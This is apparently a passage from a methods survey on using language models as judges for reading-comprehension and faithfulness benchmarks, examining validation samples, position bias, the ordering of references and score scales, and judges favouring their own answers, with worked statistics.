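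The three old judges also did much worse here than on the first test set. Macro-F1 fell from 71.5 to 56.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 69.7 to 59.7 for GPT-4o and from 70.2 to 53.2 for Claude. The earlier scores were probably too high, because Jacovi and colleagues used the same responses to pick the best of seven prompts and to report its score. The newer responses may also be harder to grade. The version 2 judges' scores could be too high for the same reason as the earlier ones, since Cheng and colleagues chose those judges from thirteen combinations of model and prompt using the same set on which they report the scores.

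Averaging many verdicts removes random errors but not a judge's bias. On the test set, the two new judges together accepted 78% of the faithful responses and 42% of the unfaithful ones. If those rates held for every answering model, scores would range from 42% for a model that was never faithful to 78% for one that always was. But on the leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below that range. Disqualified responses can explain part of the gap, but in version 1 they lowered no model's score by more than three points. The judges must have rejected responses from these two models much more readily than those in the test set. Fiedler found the same problem on multiple-choice questions.

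### Examples labelled by people

A judge may do better if it can see what people counted as unsupported in the same document. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built a method called FaithJudge on this idea. They used FaithBench, a collection of 75 news and encyclopedia articles, each with summaries by ten language models. People had marked the unsupported words in every summary, noted the relevant part of the article, and labelled each problem:

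- "unwanted" if the article contradicted the claim or did not support it
- "benign" if the claim was true but absent from the article
- "questionable" if the case was unclear

To grade one summary, the judge receives the article and the other nine summaries with all their labels. The researchers measured the results with balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp}}{2}.$$

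A judge that guesses at random scores 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, scored 84.0% with the labelled examples, accepting 176 of the 203 summaries without problems and rejecting 322 of the 396 with unwanted claims. Its best score without examples was 68.8%, with one of the FACTS Grounding prompts.

These figures leave out the summaries whose worst problem was benign or questionable. Of the 84 benign ones, the judge accepted 50 and rejected 34. All 84 would be unfaithful under a strict definition, because the article doesn't contain the added fact, but the judge did not apply that rule consistently even with nine examples. When the researchers counted benign and questionable summaries as unfaithful, balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

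Part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' standard, which is useful if the aim is to reproduce their grades. The examples may also point the judge to sentences in the article that models often misread. People must first label several answers about each document, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than new documents. The articles are also short. They come from a leaderboard at the company Vectara, where several of the researchers worked, and the median length of that leaderboard's articles is about 217 words.

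FaithBench is deliberately hard, since it uses articles on which earlier automatic graders disagreed. On question answering, which is closer to reading comprehension, the examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy less, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

Tamber and colleagues also compared single judges with majority votes. On FaithBench, a vote between Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o scored 80.7%, which was better than the best of the three alone (79.5%) but worse than o3-mini. Adding o3-mini to the vote lowered the score to 80.2%, so the weaker judges outvoted it on some summaries it had graded correctly.

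A vote among three judges of more similar strength gave mixed results. The table shows balanced accuracy on four sets of responses. In the last row, benign and questionable summaries count as unfaithful.

| Task | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of businesses from data | 85.1 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Question answering | 85.4 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
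| Summaries | 84.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| FaithBench summaries | 77.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 | 79.1 |

The vote beat the best single judge on three of the four tasks but did worse on question answering. Tamber and colleagues used o3-mini alone to save money. They found no clear sign that it favoured its own responses, since it ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash's higher. Gemini ranked o3-mini's responses narrowly above its own.

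### A whole novel or one chapter

Reading a whole novel may make a judge worse. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) split 16 recent novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o write questions about individual chunks. The models being tested then read the whole book, about 101,000 tokens on average, and answered with a short summary.

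Three experts labelled 600 sentences from these replies as faithful or not. When GPT-4o had the whole novel, it agreed with the experts on 52.9% of the labels, barely better than random guessing. When it had only the chunk the question was based on, it agreed on 91.6%, at about a twentieth of the cost. Online workers who also used the chunk agreed on 67.8%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 64.3%.

The shortcut works because the benchmark's makers know which chunk each question came from. However, the judge may mistake a true claim from another chapter for an invention. Deng and colleagues report that sentences unrelated to the chunk's key facts were the most likely to be unfaithful. For questions about the plot, the judge found only 27% of such sentences faithful. Some of the rest may be invented, but others may describe events elsewhere in the book.

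### Short answers in NovelQA

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by supplying both a reference answer and evidence. People who knew the books well, mostly students of English literature, wrote its 2,305 questions about 89 novels. The prompts for answering models average more than 200,000 tokens, but the answers should have only "one or several words". A typical question asks how many candles a character lit for a dinner in *Les Misérables*.

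GPT-4 judges each answer without receiving the novel. Its prompt tells it to act as a literature professor marking a quiz and gives it the question, the evidence, the correct answer and the model's answer. It must return C if the model's answer captures the correct meaning, and N if it contains a factual error or gives a rough number where the question needs an exact one.

To check the judge, two people graded 800 answers about novels they knew. Cohen's kappa was 0.89, similar to the agreement between two people on short answers in EVOUNA. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could grade answers against a short reference, but the length of the novel hardly matters to that task, because the judge is comparing an answer such as "three" with a reference such as "four".

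The same study used GPT-4 for a harder task without reporting a separate human check. The answering models had to quote their evidence, and GPT-4 scored the quotations from 0 to 100 for correctness, relevance and sufficiency. GPT-4's own quotations averaged 31.7 and Claude 2.1's 25.0. Agreement on C or N doesn't show that GPT-4's 100-point scores are accurate, or that the gap between the two models is real, though Wang and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a proven judge here.

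### Pairwise comparison on NarrativeQA

Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Span Question-Answering*, gave the judge the whole book. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, can read up to a million tokens. It graded single answers as correct or incorrect. It also compared answers in pairs, choosing the better one or replying "None" if both were factually wrong. The researchers left the "None" verdicts out of the ranking and randomised the order of the answers in each pair.

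They turned the remaining choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players. Each system $i$ has a strength $\gamma_i$, and the probability that it beats system $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ beat $j$, the best-fitting strengths are those that maximise

$$\ell(\gamma) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left[\ln \gamma_i - \ln(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)\right].$$

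Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength leaves the win probabilities unchanged. On questions about *Les Misérables*, Gemini with the whole book had a strength of 3.47, and Gemini with retrieved passages of up to 4,000 tokens had 0.82. These strengths imply that the whole-book version would win $3.47/(3.47+0.82)$, or 81%, of comparisons between the two.

Pairwise comparison separated the systems much more clearly than grading single answers did. On *Les Misérables*, the judge accepted 92.2% of the whole-book answers and 84.6% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers from retrieved passages. The whole-book answers won 74% of the pairwise comparisons. By the judge's own verdicts, both answers were right on at least 76.8% of the questions ($0.922 + 0.846 - 1$), so most of these wins must have depended on something other than correctness, such as the amount of detail.

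The same effect appeared when Bohnet and colleagues ranked seven systems on NarrativeQA. A judge given the whole book produced broadly the same ranking as a judge given the reference answers, except that it placed Claude 3 with retrieved passages higher. Claude tended to add details, and the judge chose its answers even over others that were also correct. A preference for detail is a poor measure of whether a model understood the story, though it may be reasonable for judging essays.

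Two judges also often disagree about which answer is better. Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo each compared 500 pairs of answers about *Les Misérables*. Without any text from the book, they agreed 71.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. With retrieved passages, agreement rose to 75.4% and kappa to 0.50. Even with the whole book, Gemini agreed with itself only 86% of the time. Bohnet and colleagues checked verdicts on correctness by hand, but compared these preferences only with those of other judges.

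### Wrong reference answers

The whole-book judge was more useful for finding mistakes in the dataset. Bohnet and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 500 NarrativeQA questions with the full story in its prompt. Judges that relied on the reference answers accepted about 65% of its answers. The researchers checked 300 of these verdicts and agreed with 95%.

Gemini, judging from the whole book, accepted more of the answers. When the researchers read the disputed cases, they found many wrong reference answers. NarrativeQA's question writers had worked from Wikipedia summaries instead of the books and scripts, so an error in a summary could end up in the reference. The 95% agreement showed only that the judges had followed the references correctly.

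The higher score may still be inaccurate. Gemini had the same book in its prompt when it wrote the answers and when it judged them, so a passage that misled it the first time could mislead it again. The hand-checked cases show that some references were wrong, but not how many of the extra acceptances were right.

### Current practice in SagaScale

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also draws on Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, but adds checks. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 103 novels in English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions from encyclopedia summaries and related excerpts from the books. GPT-4o then searched the web to confirm each answer, and the researchers removed every question that any of four leading models could answer from memory.

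The web search catches many errors, but it could also confirm a mistake that several online summaries share. The researchers found 95 of 100 randomly sampled questions fully correct, so the true share of flawed questions could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also grades the answers. Du and colleagues graded 100 answers themselves and found a kappa of 0.92 between their verdicts and GPT-4o's, but they had confirmed that every question and reference in this sample was correct. The kappa therefore doesn't cover the roughly 5% of questions where the question or reference is wrong.

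Those flawed questions may affect the score of a model near the top of the leaderboard more than the judge's mistakes do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% with the whole novel in its prompt, so about a quarter of its errors could come from flawed questions if it failed all of them. Its accuracy stayed steady as the books grew longer, unlike that of the other models with million-token windows. A model like this, used as a judge, might handle a whole novel much better than GPT-4o did for Deng and colleagues, but Du and colleagues tested Gemini only on answering questions.

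### The limits of small validation samples

Each of these benchmarks comes with some published evidence about its judges, so a rough comparison is possible. The kappas for FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge are calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Benchmark or method | Judge's task | Human-graded sample | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | check a long response against a document | 320 responses | 0.31 and 0.32 |
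| FaithJudge | check a summary against a short article, with labelled examples | 599 summaries | 0.64 |
| NovelQA | grade a short answer about a novel | 800 answers | 0.89 |
| SagaScale | grade an answer about a novel | 100 answers | 0.92 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, even though kappa also depends on how many answers were right, but smaller differences mean little. If about half the answers in SagaScale's sample were right, a kappa of 0.92 corresponds to four disagreements in 100, and the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. For FACTS Grounding, the important figure is the share of unfaithful responses that a judge catches, which was measured on only 68 responses. GPT-5 caught 68% of them (95% interval 56% to 78%).

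The makers of each benchmark also chose the sample and the grading rules. SagaScale's researchers graded the answers themselves, and NovelQA's graders had helped to write its questions. These graders know the material but may share assumptions about what counts as correct that an outside reader would question. Google keeps the FACTS Grounding test sets private, so outsiders can't check the labels or try another judge on the same responses.

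A single agreement figure can also hide differences between answering models. Tamber and colleagues compared FaithJudge's verdicts with the human labels for each of the ten models in FaithBench. FaithJudge flagged unwanted claims in fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people did, so it made these models look more faithful than they were.

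## Experiments that change the order of what the judge reads

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones shows how often the judge is wrong, but rarely why. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing a single detail that should make no difference, such as the order of the items, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and counting how many verdicts change. They need no human grades for this, because a verdict that depends on an irrelevant detail is unreliable whichever answer is right.

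### The swap test

The swap test runs a pairwise comparison twice, reversing the order of the two answers the second time. A judge that responds only to the answers' content picks the same one both times, while a judge with position bias tends to favour either the first or the second answer regardless of content.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and never declares a tie. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times. On 15 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on 5 it picks whichever comes second. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, is 20%.

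The usual measure of bias is $|P(A \text{ wins}) - 0.5|$, where A is the answer in first place. The 80 consistent pairs give first place one win each. The 15 pairs give it two wins each and the 5 pairs none, so first place wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%, and the bias is 0.05. With $f$ for the share of pairs on which first place wins twice and $s$ for the share on which second place does,

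$$\text{flip rate} = f + s, \qquad |P(A \text{ wins}) - 0.5| = \frac{|f - s|}{2}.$$

If the 20 changed verdicts had split evenly, the bias would be zero, even though a fifth of the verdicts would still depend on the order. By these formulas, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate when there are no ties.

### MT-Bench and the first GPT-4 judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the version of this test that later studies cite most. MT-Bench, its benchmark, has 80 two-part questions for chatbots, ten in each of eight categories. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

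For the swap test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders. A few verdicts were unreadable, so not every row adds up to 100%.

| Judge model | Consistent | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
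| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude favoured the first answer only 11.2% of the time and the second 28.7%, so part of its bias had apparently been towards the label "Assistant A".

This test is hard because the answers are nearly identical. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, it was consistent on 67.5% of the pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, which are close in quality, and on 98.8% of the pairs from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA 13B. Consistency also varied with the type of question. It was 36% on the humanities and 42% on writing, but 78% on extraction, the category closest to reading comprehension, and 86% on mathematics and coding. Order seems to matter less when questions have definite answers, though GPT-4's consistent verdicts on mathematics were often wrong.

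To correct for order bias, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won twice and a tie otherwise. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest picking the order at random and relying on the bias to average out over many comparisons.

With the stricter rule, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the votes on opening questions, while two people agreed on 81%. These well-known figures exclude all ties, including every comparison where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Only 859 of 1,343 votes remained. With ties included, agreement was 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between people. Claude v1 did poorly in the swap test but also reached 85% without ties, on just 648 of 1,341 votes. Counting only consistent wins makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy but leaves the closest pairs without a verdict.

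Adding three graded examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

Pairs of answers in reading comprehension are often closely matched. When Bohnet and colleagues compared answers about *Les Misérables*, for example, both answers in a pair were usually right. They randomised the order, which keeps position from favouring one system overall but does not make the individual verdicts more stable.

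### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, JudgeBench (350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). They swapped the order of the answers, and also repeated each comparison three to five times in the same order to see whether the judge gave the same verdict. The table shows nine of the judges, with position bias and repeatability measured on MT-Bench. Repeatability is corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect. The ranks are based on Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the benchmark's labels.

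| Judge model | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability | Rank, MT-Bench | Rank, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | – | – | – | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 | 19 | 17 |
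| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 | 18 | 19 |

The two judges with the largest position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also the two most repeatable. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every run of the same prompt, so getting the same score when rerunning a benchmark is not evidence against position bias.

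Across the 17 judges measured, the flip rate averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 35% in 2023, because GPT-4 was judging pairs of near-identical answers, while the 2026 judges compared answers from different models. Still, the best judges have clearly overcome most of the problem. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about one verdict in 50, while GPT-4o-mini changed more than one in three.

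The bias figures are harder to trust than the flip rates. For nine of the 17 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3 8B, the reported bias is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible without ties. MT-Bench allows ties, but the definition of bias doesn't specify how to count them. If a tie counts as A not winning, an even-handed judge that declares ties in 10% of comparisons gets $P(A \text{ wins}) = 0.45$ and an apparent bias of 0.05. Some of the bias in the table may therefore come from how often the judges declare ties.

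Norman and colleagues also turned off reasoning, or reduced it to a minimum, in the models where this was possible. Models such as GPT-5.4 might judge better or worse when they reason first.

The ranking of judges changed considerably between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranks mean little because all 21 kappas there lie between 0.376 and 0.511, whereas those on JudgeBench range from 0.271 to 0.875. A judge that matches people's preferences among chatbot answers may still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the skill that grading reading comprehension mostly depends on.

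### Ties and the gap between agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues mainly warn that raw agreement, which they call exact match, exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, has an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie).

That explanation doesn't fit the numbers. With chance agreement of one third, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of

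$$\frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.77.$$

The two figures probably differ because exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.511 implies an agreement of $0.333 + 0.667 \times 0.511$, or about 67%, on all the comparisons, which is close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included. So about half of the 34-point gap probably comes from the ties, and the other half from the correction for chance.

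The RewardBench results support this reading. RewardBench's labels have no ties, so chance agreement is about one half, and Gemini's exact match of 0.956 should give a kappa of about 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.898. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but it's worth checking that the kappa and the exact match were calculated on the same answers.

### The same judge on other texts

A judge's position bias on one dataset does not reliably predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to have fairly little position bias in the table above, but *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 of its comparisons as biased on SummEval, a collection of summaries of news articles. In 794 of these, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one it chose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, with 273 such cases against 27 for the first, while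 DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 68 against 38.

Order had less effect in tests on question answering. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 compared pairs of answers from three question-answering datasets. Neither model changed any verdict on TruthfulQA or QAMPARI when the order of the answers was swapped. On ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need long answers, GPT-4.1 again changed none and Opus changed a small share. The tests were small, but the results fit the pattern from MT-Bench that order matters less when answers are clearly right or wrong.

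### Using both orders without discarding the close pairs

Calling every inconsistent pair a tie discards information about how strongly the judge preferred one answer in each order. Suppose the judge gives answer X a 90% probability of being better when X comes first, and 40% when X comes second. Its two verdicts conflict, but the average probability is 65%, which favours X.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, giving half a point for a tie. Picking a verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts was 56.7% accurate on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench. Averaging the probabilities first raised accuracy to 73.1% and 78.1%. The improvement is large because this small judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed so often. Averaging the probabilities requires access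 to those of the judge's output tokens, which many providers of closed models don't release.

Another option is to estimate the effect of order and remove it. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bohnet and colleagues used to rank their systems, can take an extra factor $\theta$ for coming first:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ when } i \text{ comes first}) = \frac{\theta\gamma_i}{\theta\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

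At $\theta = 1$, order has no effect. At $\theta = 2$, the first of two equally good answers wins two thirds of the time. *DIAL* (2026) extends models of this kind to several judges at once. It estimates the order effect separately from the judges' agreement with people, to make better use of a small number of human comparisons.

### The order of the reference answers

Most reading-comprehension judges grade one answer at a time against a reference, so there are no competing answers whose order could matter. Other parts of the prompt can still be reordered. The reference can come before or after the candidate answer, and Han and colleagues averaged over both orders in *Judge's Verdict*. When a question has several reference answers, they can also be listed in any order.

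Thakur and colleagues tested whether the order of the reference answers affects a judge's verdict. They kept the trivia question, the prompt and the answer the same, shuffled the references into three orders, and counted how often a judge gave the same verdict all three times. The larger judges were consistent. The smaller ones, apart from Mistral 7B, changed their verdicts more often, and an answer was more likely to pass if the reference it matched came early in the list.

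One question was what Aberdeen is known as, and the answer being judged was "Granite City". The references included that exact phrase and variants such as "The Granite City" and "Granite City (disambiguation)". Llama 2 7B accepted the answer when the references were in one order and rejected it when they were in another. In other cases, small judges seemed to lose track of the references and graded from their own knowledge.

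An exact-match check before the judge, as Ho and colleagues recommend, would have caught the Aberdeen answer, but it doesn't help when the right answer is a paraphrase. Sending each reference in a separate prompt removes the order but gives a wrong answer several chances to pass. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers in each prompt and its mistakes are independent, it will accept about 23% of them when there are five references ($1 - 0.95^5$). In practice, mistakes on the same answer are probably related, which would make the increase smaller. With a strong judge, a single prompt with the whole list looks like the better choice.

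### The order of the scores

A judge that grades on a scale usually gets a list describing what each score means. Choosing from that list resembles answering a multiple-choice question, so the judge may favour a particular position in the list. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested this by listing the scores in ascending, descending and random order. This bias is hard to detect, since a judge may often choose the fourth description simply because many answers deserve a 4.

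Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two effects by rotating the list of scores. They started with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then used 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on, and did the same with the reversed list. Across the ten resulting orders, each score appears in each position twice. A judge that ignores position will therefore choose the score in each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserve.

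Six open-weight judges graded chatbot answers, stories and news summaries in this way. The table shows how often four of them chose the first and last places.

| Judge model | First place, SummEval | Last place, SummEval | First place, MT-Bench | Last place, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 17.4% | 22.8% |
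| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 18.9% | 26.2% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single order is safe for every judge. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B, the two most biased judges here, were less biased on MT-Bench, where the prompt included a reference answer. The reference may have reduced the bias, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Scales with two options matter most for reading comprehension, where the labels are usually "correct" and "incorrect". Xu and colleagues found that five of the six judges were more biased with two options than with three or five. Their figures imply that Gemma 3 27B chose one of the two positions about 59% of the time. The bias should be smaller for a short answer that plainly matches its reference than for a story of middling quality, which fits neither end of a scale, but the study didn't test short answers of this kind.

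When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. With Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge, the average score for news summaries on one criterion changed by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, depending on where that criterion appeared in the list.

These shifts can change which answer wins. When Xu and colleagues replaced scores from the usual ascending order with averages over all ten orders, the top answer out of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably doesn't account for all the changes. A single order gives whole-number scores, which often tie, and averaging over ten orders breaks many of the ties. This would also explain why the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS 120B, which had almost no position bias.

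Averaging over orders brought the scores closer to human ones, mainly for the strongly biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Running the same order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from varying the order. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Giving it two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

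## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

An answer's grade should not depend on who wrote it or where it appears in the prompt. Authorship is harder to test than order, because researchers can swap two answers without changing their text, but a different author writes a different answer, which may also be better or worse. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better that often.

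### Three explanations for the same verdict

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a story is B. A language model answers C, and later, as the judge, it picks its own C over another model's B. It may have misread the story in the same way twice, in which case it would pick C whoever had written it. It may also favour text in its own style. If its answer had been right, there would be nothing to explain. Each possibility needs a different comparison:

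| Why the judge picks its own answer | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The answer is better | check it against the right answer or an independent measure of quality |
| The judge repeats the mistake it made when answering | give the judge another model's wrong answer to the same question |
| The judge favours its own style or name | keep the content and change the wording or the author label |

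When a judge repeats a mistake from its own answer while grading, it inflates its own score as much as favouritism does. It also inflates the scores of other models that make the same mistake, and hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't prevent this.

### Recognition and preference in news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. Most later work builds on their results. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets, which also supplied human summaries. The researchers showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another author and asked either which it had written or which it preferred. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own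 summary, so a score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, XSUM | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to recognise its summaries | 0.896 | 0.959 | 0.898 | 0.970 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to pick the longer summary | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.567 | 0.188 |

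Llama 2's scores stayed close to 0.5 throughout, but this doesn't show that it judged fairly, because it reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed. The quality of GPT-4's summaries explains part of its preference for them, but probably not all of it. Human raters preferred them to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 500 articles increased both its ability to recognise its own output and its preference for that output. Across all the models the researchers trained, the two scores had a roughly linear relationship, which they took as evidence that recognition causes preference.

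The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation for the straight line. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary pushed both CNN scores below 0.2. Both scores would fall like this if GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually shorter and the trained model picked the longer summary whichever question it was asked. Training on recognition might likewise have taught the model to pick its own text whenever it saw two summaries. The straight line would then be little evidence about judges without such training.

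Panickssery and colleagues also labelled the summaries with their authors' names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with the correct names and 0.32 with the names swapped. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the names lowered the preference only from 0.94 to 0.89. These results all concern summaries, where no reference answer settles which text is better.

### Short answers with a reference

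Ho and colleagues tested for self-preference on reading comprehension, with the reference answer in the judge's prompt. Four models answered the questions and graded their own answers, and six other judges also graded each model's answers. They looked for answers that the model that wrote them accepted but the other judges rejected. Their reported percentages refer to answers that failed exact match.

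| Model judging its own answers | All six others reject | At least five reject | At least four reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.77% | 12.04% | 14.77% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.63% | 2.06% | 4.48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26% | 0.77% | 1.62% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.14% | 0.34% | 0.85% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that self-preference isn't a concern, because a clear reference answer leaves little room for it. This is plausible, since a judge that compares "29 April" with "30 April" doesn't have to decide which answer is more convincing. But a rate of 5.77% isn't negligible. About 54% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on Quoref failed exact match, so that rate would add about three points to its score.

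Those three points may not come from favouritism, because a lenient judge will often be the only one to accept an answer, whoever wrote it. Llama 3.1 8B was lenient in the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, whose estimates imply that it accepted about 19% of wrong answers, compared with 10% for Llama 3.1 70B. To separate leniency from favouritism, Ho and colleagues would also have needed to count how often Llama 3.1 8B was the only judge to accept other models' answers.

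A fuller test would compare two judges on two sets of wrong answers. Let $a_{j,m}$ be the share of model $m$'s wrong answers that judge $j$ accepts. For a judge $J$, another answering model $M$ and an outside judge $K$, the favour that $J$ shows itself is

$$(a_{J,J} - a_{J,M}) - (a_{K,J} - a_{K,M}).$$

The first bracket removes $J$'s general leniency, and the second allows for the possibility that $J$'s wrong answers are easier to mistake for right ones. Suppose $J$ accepts 19% of its own wrong answers and 16% of $M$'s, while $K$ accepts 10% of $J$'s and 8% of $M$'s. The first difference is three percentage points and the second is two, so $J$ favours its own answers by only one percentage point.

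The missing baseline matters less for the two largest models, since allowing for leniency could only lower their figures. The strictest count could miss some cases, because it excludes any answer that even one lenient judge among the other six accepts. But the figure for Qwen 2 72B is still below 1% when the count includes answers accepted by up to two other judges, who could be the two related models on the list.

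### The same kind of task without a reference

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words each. Each answering model picked an option and gave a reason. The judge then saw the passage, the question and two of these answers, but not the answer key. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge chose the same answer regardless of which was shown first.

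DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, although its answer was right in only 66%. Weaker models chose their own answers too rarely.

A judge that is usually right when it prefers its own answer can still be very poor at spotting its own mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In one test, Qwen 2.5 72B compared its own mathematics answers with another model's, where exactly one of the two was right. When it preferred its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. However, in the few pairs where its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

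Suppose a strong model judges 100 pairs of answers, where each pair includes one of its own answers and exactly one answer is right. The model's own answer is right in 96 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all of those and in three of the other four. Its preference for itself is justified in 96 of 99 cases, but it misses three of its four mistakes. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't make a model a safe judge of its own answers.

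### Wrong answers by other models

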